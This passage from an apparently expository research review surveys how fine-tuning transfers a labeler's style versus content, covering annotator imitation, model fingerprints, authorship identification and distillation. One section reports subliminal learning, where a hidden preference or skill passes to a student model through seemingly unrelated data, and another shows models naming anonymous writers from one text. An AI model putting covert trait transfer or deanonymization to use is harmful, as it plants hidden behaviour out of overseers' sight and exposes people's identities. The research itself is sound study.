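| Profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 49.4 | 28.2 | 94.7 | 51.0 |
| One SFT adapter for all four, with numbers | 31.2 | 26.3 | 80.0 | 45.5 |
| Separate SFT adapters | 84.5 | 30.0 | 92.9 | 51.2 |
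| CAPO | 86.7 | 32.8 | 96.4 | 56.0 |

SFT on one person's responses clearly teaches a model some of that person's style, which the model then applies to new items. On VariErr the resemblance is obvious only in averages, as it was in the annotators' own writing. CAPO adds a modest improvement. In a variant that also allowed pairs with different labels, the Llama adapters' output became slightly more recognizable than the annotators' own writing, which suggests that this kind of training can exaggerate a person's habits. Larger models needed less training to imitate people. With a profile and 50 examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 72.5 percent on the VariErr classifier.

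The separate adapters also matched the target annotator's labels more often. On VariErr, agreement rose from 47.2 percent for the untrained Qwen model to 63.8 percent after SFT. Some of this gain could come from general improvement at the task, so it doesn't show that the adapters learned each annotator's individual opinions.

The single adapter for all four annotators most resembles ordinary SFT on a mixed dataset, except that the prompt also gave the annotator's number. The models made little use of this number on VariErr, where the classifier's figure was 31.2 percent for Qwen and 25.6 percent for Llama. On R2, where the annotators differ more, the figure was 80.0 percent for Qwen but only 30.5 percent for Llama. The benefit of identifying the annotator evidently depends on the model and on how distinctive the annotators are. With only about 1,000 training responses in each dataset, the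 models may also have had too little data to connect a number with a person.

### When style scores flatter the model

The classifier that scored these imitations was trained on human responses, including those used to train the adapters. Jung and An (2026), in *SeenRef*, show that such overlap can make an imitation look closer to its author than it is. They had a language model reduce 294 comments from Korean Wikipedia discussions, each by a different author, to bullet points. For each author, they trained an adapter on up to eight of that author's other comments and used it to turn the bullet points back into a full comment. Because the bullet points kept most of the content, the adapter had to supply the author's style.

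Jung and An scored the results with an authorship verifier, a model that estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. The adapter's output scored 0.32 below the author's real comment when compared with a text from the adapter's training data, and 0.70 below when compared with four texts it had not trained on. Using a training text for the comparison had therefore inflated the score by 0.38. In a test with 160 English-speaking authors, one verifier rated the imitations as more typical of the author than the author's own comments, but only when the comparison texts came from the training data.

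Memorization does not seem to explain the inflation, because an adapter that recited its training texts only 1.7 percent of the time showed the same estimated inflation as one that recited them 95.5 percent of the time. Stopping training earlier made the inflation undetectable but ruined about a third of the outputs. Jung and An found no clear inflation in adapters trained on 32 texts. Chen and colleagues trained their adapters on at least 250, so their classifier results may be sound. Their judge also compared the output with human responses that the adapters had never seen, although it found weaker resemblance.

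The adapters did imitate individual authors to some extent, even without inflated scores. When the comparison text was the author's original comment, the author's own adapter scored higher than an adapter trained on someone else in 70.6 percent of cases. Similar topics may explain part of that advantage. In another experiment, Jung and An trained an adapter on many authors together and then trained it further on one. The second step did not increase character overlap with the original comment. Much of what the adapters had learned was apparently common to Wikipedia discussions rather than specific to one author.

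### Recognizing models and their students

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found the kind of fingerprint that Ren and Sutherland had suspected. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, collected 11,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right on 97.1 percent of new answers, compared with 20 percent by chance. With only the first token of each answer, accuracy was still about 50 percent.

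Word choice accounts for a large part of this. After the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier still reached 88.9 percent accuracy. When they replaced everything except the layout (headings, bold text, lists and so on) with placeholders, it reached 73.1 percent. A classifier could also identify the original model after another model rewrote the answers, with an accuracy of 91.4 percent on paraphrases, 91.8 percent on Chinese translations and 58.1 percent on one-paragraph summaries. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in meaning. But paraphrases and translations tend to preserve the length of an answer and the order of its points, so some of the remaining signal may still come from form.

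There is strong evidence that ordinary SFT transfers a labeler's style to the student when the labeler is another model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same kind of prompts. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9 percent of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling those two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where chance is 50. The students learned these styles by predicting the teacher's text, without being asked to imitate a particular model.

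By late 2026, large models could recognize such fingerprints without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked other models to name the source of each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 20 percent of those from eight other laboratories.

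Some of the detectors' mistakes may reveal that one model was trained on another's outputs. The three best detectors attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and by GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Yet one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93 percent of the texts by the older Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. Anthropic has reported that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs without permission. The detectors also tend to name a familiar laboratory when they don't recognize a model, which could produce the same error. However, all three noted a dry wit in the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts that they associated with Claude, and they found it much less often in texts by the older Kimi and GLM models.

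### Naming people from a single text

The same models can often identify human writers. Desai and colleagues obtained 15,136 anonymous peer reviews, written by 3,342 researchers for a machine-learning conference in 2020 and never made public. Given one review, with no list of candidates and no web access, Fable 5.2 named the right person 55 percent of the time. Desai and colleagues did not train it for this, so it must have learned to connect people with their writing during its earlier training. That training included many explicit labels, though, because web pages often carry the author's name.

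Some clues to the writer's identity are in the content of a text. A review, for example, shows what its author knows and cares about. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text with an AI only partly protected the writer, because these clues remained. How often a model can identify the writer also depends on the setting. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79 percent of comments in a Reddit forum about the programming language C++, but only 13 percent in one about anthropology.

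Success also depends on how much of a person's writing the model has encountered. Opus 5.5 identified 92 percent of the stories by authors it said it knew well, but none of the 91 by authors it didn't know. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported a similar pattern with an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026). The model named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It failed on messages by friends who publish little, but in several cases it named someone else from the same circle of friends. Piper suspects that people pick up verbal habits from their subculture.

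A model probably couldn't identify most annotators from one answer, but it might still recognize the style of a group, such as annotators who worked from the same guidelines.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can learn more than style from its teacher. In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest with standard SFT. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favorite animal far more often than it did before.

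Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. One version mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its responses, up from 8.9 percent before fine-tuning, when tested with the same system prompt used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9 percent. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network.

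In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did observe the effect when training a whole network, though a much smaller one. They also found it between models that differed in initial parameters, training data or architecture, but it was usually much weaker. Among the Pythia students that ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated student, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial parameters and the order of training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families.

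Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers carries the preference. They replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Training on these sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo models. The teacher's number frequencies alone were therefore enough to pass on part of a preference for an animal.

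Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters with 95.2 percent accuracy. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to counting or spelling. SFT on the remaining answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a fresh copy of the original model from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. In a version of the experiment with a smaller gain, training on answers from a model that had not been trained to count letters did not change accuracy.

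The transfer was less complete for a skill that the original model lacked entirely, predicting the four outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. After SFT on unrelated text from a teacher that had learned the task, the student always replied with four integers in the right format, which the original model had almost never done, but the integers were no better than guesses. Only a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each step, instead of the single token the teacher chose, learned part of the task itself.

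Subliminal learning shows that text can pass on a preference it never mentions. This is relevant to the claim that a model which learns how a labeler writes will also learn what the labeler believes. But the effect is strongest when teacher and student start out as the same model, which is never true of a human labeler. The student also acquires the preference as its own. If a student starts to favor cats, that doesn't mean it has learned to predict that its teacher favors them, and the 2021 argument is about this kind of prediction.

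### The missing measurement

None of these studies trained a model on unnamed free-form answers from several labelers and then measured how well it had learned to tell the labelers apart. Geva and colleagues had many annotators, but they wrote the inputs. Chen and colleagues had several people respond to the same items, but either trained a separate adapter for each person or gave the model the person's number. Sun and colleagues used a single teacher for each student model.

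A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the labelers' names and one without. The difference in their losses on new answers would estimate how much the name helps that model predict them. Researchers could test whether the copy without names infers the labeler anyway by showing it the opening of one of Ana's answers and checking whether its predictions for the rest shift toward her habits. They could also look for her identity in the network's internal activations, as Higuchi and colleagues did for artificial grammars.

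Such a test wouldn't show whether the model had learned Ana's beliefs along with her phrasing. To separate the two, researchers would need labelers whose opinions vary independently of their style, so that some people who write like Ana disagree with her. Chen and colleagues' datasets are too small for this, because each has only four annotators, and each annotator has one style and one set of opinions.

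## What happens to content while a model is trained on wording

A model can be rewarded for wording and still learn content. The loss adds a penalty for wording to a penalty for content, so a model that has learned the labeler's phrasing can still lower its loss by moving probability from wrong answers to right ones. This incentive doesn't guarantee that models do so, but the best evidence that they can comes from pretraining, where they learn from raw text and nobody marks which strings mean the same thing.

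### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues use an equivalence judge, which they call a *collapsing function*, to assign each answer to its content class. The class with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent.

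Cross-entropy never mentions meanings, but it does penalize poor calibration. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions and right on only 60 percent of them. It could scale down every string in its favorite class until the class totals 60 percent, and scale up all the other strings to compensate. Each wording would keep its share of its class, so the wording loss wouldn't change. With two possible answers, the average content loss would fall from

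$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining leaves no such easy improvements to be made.

The gain in this example is only 0.023 per answer, about 1/35 of the gain from learning Ana's favorite phrasings in the earlier example. If the reward for wording crowded out content, a model would probably miss a gain this small.

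The adjustment also has to be easy for the model to learn. Because the model writes one token at a time, it must start shifting probability at the first word, before it has named an hour. To do that, it has to estimate how likely the answer it is starting is to mean nine o'clock. A model can plausibly make this estimate for a simple factual question, but usually not for a math problem that it solves through chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, because it can't predict what answer the reasoning will reach.

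This predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, should be calibrated when they answer in a few words or a full sentence. It also predicts that chain of thought can break the calibration, as can training methods that reward good answers instead of using cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question.

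Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is ideal. On a set of mostly competition-level math problems, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had errors of 0.017 to 0.031 for short and full-sentence answers. With chain of thought, the errors rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. The instruction-tuned versions of the same models had errors of 0.10 to 0.95, depending on the style of answer. Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. Full sentences can be worded in many more ways than single words can, yet the base models were well calibrated with both.

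One comparison covers three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. In this family, at least, calibration worsened mostly after SFT, the cross-entropy stage.

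Calibration is weaker than knowledge, however. A model could be perfectly calibrated after learning only how common each closing time is in the city, without learning the hours of any particular pharmacy. Calibration also depends on the data, because the theorem counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference. A model trained on a labeler's outdated closing times could therefore be well calibrated about what the labeler would write but wrong about the actual hours. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behavior on TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions.

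### Where a tuned model departs from its base

If a base model already has much of the content, SFT may mostly change the form. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared models before and after tuning, token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat respond to 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. They counted a token as shifted if the base model ranked it below third.

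The base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token at 77.7 percent of positions, and that token was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent. The shifted tokens, which fell outside the top three, were mostly words like "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". In a response about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" was the first choice of both models. The differences between the models were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were tuned with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, also had few shifted tokens.

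Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training by giving base models a fixed prompt with three examples written in the style of an AI assistant. On their evaluation, some base models with this prompt matched or outscored their tuned versions.

The token count probably makes tuning look more superficial than it is. The base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text so far, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already settles most of how the response will go. The count also weights all tokens equally. Even if "cannot" is the only shifted token in a long response, it may have turned an answer into a refusal.

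Lin and colleagues took their result as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches them which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "format" are too vague to test, and instead measures how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. After post-training (everything that follows pretraining, including SFT), much shorter programs could reach the same strong performance. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use.

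But easier access involves more than style. *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on models' internal workings at different stages of training and found that post-training changed how models draw on the information in a text when they process a question. The change involved weights in the network's early layers, far from where output words are chosen, and it affected the quality of the models' judgments.

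### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured style and knowledge in the same models. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers collected from the web. Crowd workers then compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70 percent of the best models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

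The table compares LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's before and after training. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first to give a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to ChatGPT | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
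| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitation models didn't gain ChatGPT's knowledge along with its style. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models also didn't improve on a broad multiple-choice exam or a programming test. When Gudibande and colleagues asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model's answer was laid out like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

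The fall on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference. A model that has learned to reply in chatty paragraphs can lose points for its wording. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. The same problem makes their one success hard to interpret. When they trained the models on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's brief answers, the scores rose to 22 and 27. Those examples could have taught the models some facts, but they also taught them to answer in a few words. The lack of progress in programming is harder to explain this way, since that test runs the code instead of comparing its wording.

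Larger base models improved the scores, but more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract what it already knows. Training also favors style over content because a stylistic habit, unlike most facts, helps on nearly every question.

### How confident references teach a model to make things up

A true reference can still train a model to give false answers. Suppose a model has never come across a pharmacy's opening hours, but the labeler knows them and writes "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." Other references in the dataset are just as definite about other shops the model doesn't know.

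At first, the model learns what these references have in common. Each is a full sentence with an exact hour, and none contains "I'm not sure" or "Call ahead to check". The model can't predict the hour, so the best it can do is give each hour a probability that reflects how common it is. When a customer asks about a shop that wasn't in the data, the model picks an hour from this distribution and states it in the labeler's confident style. If researchers sampled 50 answers, they would see the uncertainty in how the hours vary. But the customer gets only one answer, and its wording doesn't show that it is a guess, so a model that is calibrated over meanings can still mislead people.

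With further training on the same examples, the model can lower its loss by memorizing each shop's hour, which means putting nearly all its probability on one hour that it previously had no basis for favoring. If it does the same for unfamiliar shops, even repeated sampling will no longer reveal that it is guessing.

Before experiments tested the idea, John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg warned that fine-tuning a model on knowledge it lacks trains it to guess. Gudibande and colleagues cite this warning and add that developers may therefore want to avoid imitating better models.

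Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory and varied the proportion of training examples whose facts were new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly.

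The result fits the explanation above but doesn't isolate the role of form, because the researchers varied what the model knew, not how confidently the references were worded. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings that point to different causes. In the first, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the references for training examples that had also been unfamiliar. This comes close to testing the role of form directly, and it suggests that a model would learn to say it doesn't know if those references were worded that way. In the second, learning new facts made the names in the answers more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which could produce false answers whatever the tone of the references.

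Researchers could separate the two by training one copy of a model on confident references and another on references that have "I don't know" in place of any fact the model hasn't learned. The labeler would have to write the second set based on what the model has learned, which may be quite different from what the labeler knows.

### What students of reasoning models copy

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, known as traces, in which they try approaches, check results and change course. Developers often use SFT to train smaller models on these traces, which is a form of *distillation*. For each question, the smaller model is trained to imitate thousands of tokens written in another model's style.

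Students copy the teacher's style very closely. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace before training, an average of 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. It was then trained on 40,000 traces from Kimi K3, of which only 10.6 percent contained backtracking. After SFT, the student backtracked in 12.6 percent of its traces. The teacher was given the recorded solutions and prompted to reason concisely, so it may have had less need to backtrack than a student working alone.

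In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether student models also learn when to think for longer. They compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took to solve the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 0.34 for six students trained on its traces. The students' starting models had averaged 0.53. The students learned to write about as much as the teacher overall, but they didn't learn to reserve the longer reasoning for problems people find hard. They used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as their starting models.

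Hu and colleagues call this superficial mimicry, but the students' average accuracy also rose from 85.7 to 90.0 percent. Their accuracy on logical syllogisms rose from 83.9 to 96.4 percent. The problems that take people the longest aren't necessarily the hardest for a language model, so a weaker match with human timing doesn't prove that the longer reasoning was useless.

There is also evidence that students can learn something more general than wording. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models wrote their own solutions to short math problems in English and learned from a teacher's probabilities for each token. When the teacher was derived from the same model as the student, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy even on Chinese problems and on problems that needed much longer reasoning. Learning English phrasing alone is unlikely to explain this. A teacher derived from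 a different model helped less, even when it was the stronger teacher. This training method differs from SFT on fixed references and may make substance easier to learn.

Unfamiliar wording can also keep a model from learning better content. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that small models trained on a stronger model's polished math solutions can do worse than those trained on their own solutions. It attributes this to the stronger model's style being harder for the small model to learn, even where the logic is better.

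### When style is part of the method

Some habits that look stylistic may make a model's reasoning more effective. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much as DeepSeek-R1 did, and suggested that this style of reasoning was more effective.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to separate the style of reasoning from its quality. They had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write solutions that imitated the structure of R1's traces, with phrases like "Wait" and "What if" at the turning points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these solutions scored 64.2 percent on competition math problems, up from 36.4 percent. Training on R1's own traces gave 68.4 percent, and on the final answers alone, 40.6 percent. Even imitation traces altered to end in wrong answers raised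 the score to 48.2 percent.

These results don't show that the phrases alone improve reasoning. As Lippmann and Yang point out, the altered traces still contained correct reasoning up to the final answer. They also didn't train a student on ordinary GPT-4o solutions without the phrases, so part of the gain may come from seeing worked solutions. But GPT-4o's own score on the same problems rose from 75.4 to 81.2 percent when they gave it the instructions for writing in this style, so asking a model to pause and check can evidently change its answers as well as its wording.

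In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of phrases separately from the effect of the order of the reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 correct traces, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on four math tests |
|---|---:|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
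| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Removing the keywords lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, while shuffling the steps erased most of the gain. The student trained on shuffled steps had still learned the style. More than 92 percent of its responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Another student, trained with two thirds of the steps deleted, used such keywords 45 times as often as the original model and was slightly less accurate.

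Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content doesn't, but by "content" they mean the details within each step. Here, content also includes what an answer does, such as checking a result, so "Wait" is part of the content if a real check follows it and only form otherwise. The order of sentences can be form in a description of the pharmacy, where either the hours or the parking could come first, but not in a proof where each step depends on the last.

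The value of such a procedure also varies with the task. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explored and verified more than the models they started from. This could lower their accuracy on ordinary competition problems, where they sometimes kept going unnecessarily, but raise it on the Game of 24, a puzzle that requires trying many ways to combine four numbers to make 24. An equivalence judge that checks only the final answer would treat all this exploration as form, even when the model needed it to solve the puzzle.

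## Losses that tolerate paraphrase

A loss that rewarded only content would drop the penalty for wording and keep −log *p*(*k* | *x*), where *k* is the content class of the reference. Shifting probability from "At nine" to "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." would then leave the loss unchanged. But computing this loss exactly requires summing the probabilities of every correct string, and nobody can list them all. Researchers have instead designed losses that give credit to some strings besides the reference. These losses differ in how those strings are chosen, and so in which changes of wording they ignore.

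### Matching phrases in any position

*Don't Take It Literally* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the edit-invariant sequence loss for cases where the reference is only a rough guide to the right output, such as when it contains typing errors. In one example, "a cat is on the red blanket" and "on the red blanket there is a cat" mean the same thing, but no word matches when the sentences are compared position by position. They share most of their phrases, so the loss compares each phrase of the reference with phrases throughout the output.

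The phrases are *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Each word counts as one token in the table, which shows how many n-grams of "a cat is on the red blanket" appear in four other sentences.

| Output | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| on the red blanket there is a cat | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| a cat is on the crimson blanket | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
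| a cat is on the blue blanket | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| a blanket is on the red cat | 7 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

The reordered sentence keeps every word and most of the pairs. But "crimson" gets no credit for meaning the same as "red", so the sentence containing it scores the same as one with the wrong color. The last sentence reverses the scene, yet it matches only one pair fewer than the correct paraphrase.

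A model produces probabilities rather than one fixed output, so Liu and colleagues start from the expected number of times an n-gram *w* appears. If *P*ⱼ(*w*) is the probability that *w* starts at position *j*, and there are *J* possible positions, the loss for *w* is

$$-\log \sum_{j=1}^{J} P_j(w).$$

A high probability at any one position is enough to make this small. Unfortunately, *P*ⱼ(*w*) covers every text the model could have written before position *j*, which makes it impossible to compute in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore let the model generate some text and use *g*ⱼ(*w*), the probability of *w* at position *j* given what the model has generated so far. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and it follows that

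$$-\log \sum_{j=1}^{J} P_j(w) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{E}\big[\log g_j(w)\big],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over generated texts. Training can then lower the right-hand side, which is computable.

As a side effect, this upper bound penalizes a low probability at every position, even where the phrase doesn't belong. Suppose *w* could start in only two places, and one model gives it a probability of 0.98 in the first and 0.0001 in the second, while another gives it 0.4 in both. The original loss is lower for the first model (0.02 versus 0.22), but the upper bound is lower for the second (0.92 versus 4.62). Liu and colleagues note that minimizing the bound can push a model toward equal probabilities at all positions, which makes training collapse.

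They prevent this with *position selection*, which gives each position a weight *q*ⱼ that is larger where *w* is already more probable:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{J} q_j \log g_j(w).$$

With weights proportional to the probabilities, the losses in the example would be 0.02 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. The actual weights also include some random noise, so that the model doesn't settle too early on the wrong position.

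The calculation is fast because it is a convolution, the operation image-recognition networks use to find a pattern anywhere in a picture. The model's log probabilities form a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each position. A window *n* columns wide slides along the table and, at each position, adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in *w*. The result is exact for models that predict all positions independently, but approximate for models that write one token at a time, because each prediction depends on the tokens the model generated rather than the earlier tokens of *w*. The exact calculation took about 15 times as long as the approximation.

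The full loss averages over all n-grams of a given length and can combine several lengths, typically two to four. If *n* is the length of the reference, only one n-gram and one position remain, and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. *n* therefore determines how much the loss penalizes reordering.

To test the edit-invariant loss, Liu and colleagues took 29,000 pairs of German and English image captions and corrupted the English references by shuffling, repeating and blanking out words. They fine-tuned BART, a small pretrained model, with cross-entropy and then with the edit-invariant loss. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many n-grams a translation shares with a clean reference. Once each type of noise exceeded 30 percent, the cross-entropy model failed completely, while the model trained with the edit-invariant loss still scored high. In one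 example with 50 percent repetition, the cross-entropy model wrote "small dogs dogs play on on a a grassy grassy field field". The other model wrote "15 large dogs playing on a fenced terrain next to a house", which is nearly right.

The two losses did about equally well when the references had little or no noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loss tolerates mistakes in references, but not that it improves training when the reference is one of many correct wordings.

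The loss did help on cleaner data with models that predict all the words of a translation at once and so have trouble keeping them in order. It raised one such model's BLEU score on English-to-German translation from 9.12 to 15.46. Switching to a single, more predictable labeler helped more. When the model was trained with cross-entropy on another model's translations instead of human references, its score rose from 9.12 to 17.9. Combining the two changes raised it to 22.2, compared with 27.48 for a standard model that writes one word at a time.

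A loss that tolerates changes in word order also leaves most of the incentive to learn a labeler's style. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, their classifier could still tell models apart, because much of a model's style lies in its choice of words. The edit-invariant loss still rewards matching the labeler's word choice.

### Rewarding similar meaning

A loss can give credit for synonyms if it compares embeddings instead of words. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases so that sentences with the same meaning would have similar embeddings. The encoder embeds a sentence by averaging the 300-dimensional vectors of its tokens, and the score for two sentences is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Models trained with this score alone could write long, repetitive sentences, so the researchers multiplied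 it by a mild penalty for any difference in length from the reference.

They then trained translation models by *minimum risk training*. For each source sentence *x*, the model proposes a set *U* of eight translations. If *s*(*u*, *y*) is the score of translation *u* against the reference *y*, the loss is

$$\sum_{u \in U} \big(1 - s(u, y)\big)\, \frac{p(u \mid x)}{\sum_{u' \in U} p(u' \mid x)}.$$

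The fraction is the translation's share of the probability within the set. Moving probability from a low-scoring translation to a high-scoring one lowers the loss, while moving it between two translations with the same score leaves the loss unchanged. If the score measured equivalence perfectly, all correct translations would have the same score and the reward for guessing the labeler's wording would disappear.

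This score can rank a wrong answer above a correct one, because an average ignores word order. "A blanket is on the red cat" contains the same words as the reference about the cat, so it scores 1. The correct paraphrase has an extra word, and the length penalty alone limits it to 0.965. Averaging can also hide mistakes about numbers and negation. "It opens at 8 and closes at 9" has the same embedding as "It opens at 9 and closes at 8", and "open on Sunday, not Monday" has the same one as "open on Monday, not Sunday".

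The encoder does respond when a number or a negative word appears in only one of the two sentences. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll," the translation "None of this takes a toll" scored 54.52 out of 100 for similarity, while "All of this is certain to take its toll" scored 77.20. Models trained with this score also translated numbers more accurately than models trained to maximize BLEU, by an average of 1.48 points on a 100-point scale. Wieting and colleagues attribute the gains on such words to their large influence on the sentence embedding.

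Translation quality improved modestly overall. For German to English, BLEU rose from 27.52 with cross-entropy to 28.56 with the similarity score as the reward, compared with 27.92 when BLEU itself was the reward. Human translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5. Compared with cross-entropy, the similarity score raised the average rating from 0.93 to 1.00 for German and from 1.22 to 1.31 for Russian, though only the Russian gain was statistically significant. For Turkish, the rating fell from 0.98 to 0.78 because the model repeated itself. These models were weak by later standards, since a rating of 1 means that a translation has the right topic but the wrong meaning.

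The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate several complete translations for every training example. The model also has to translate reasonably well already, since the method can only select among the translations it generates. Wieting and colleagues first trained with cross-entropy for 200 passes through the data, then kept it at 20 to 40 percent of the weight to keep the output fluent, so training still rewarded exact wording, but less than before.

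Related methods sample answers at random and raise the probability of those that score well, so the gradient varies a great deal with the answers sampled. Liu and colleagues cite this variance as a reason to prefer their loss, and note that almost all earlier attempts had to start from a model trained with cross-entropy. A finer score helps somewhat. The eight translations of a sentence often tied on BLEU but almost never on the similarity score, so the model had more differences to learn from.

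### Training on many paraphrases

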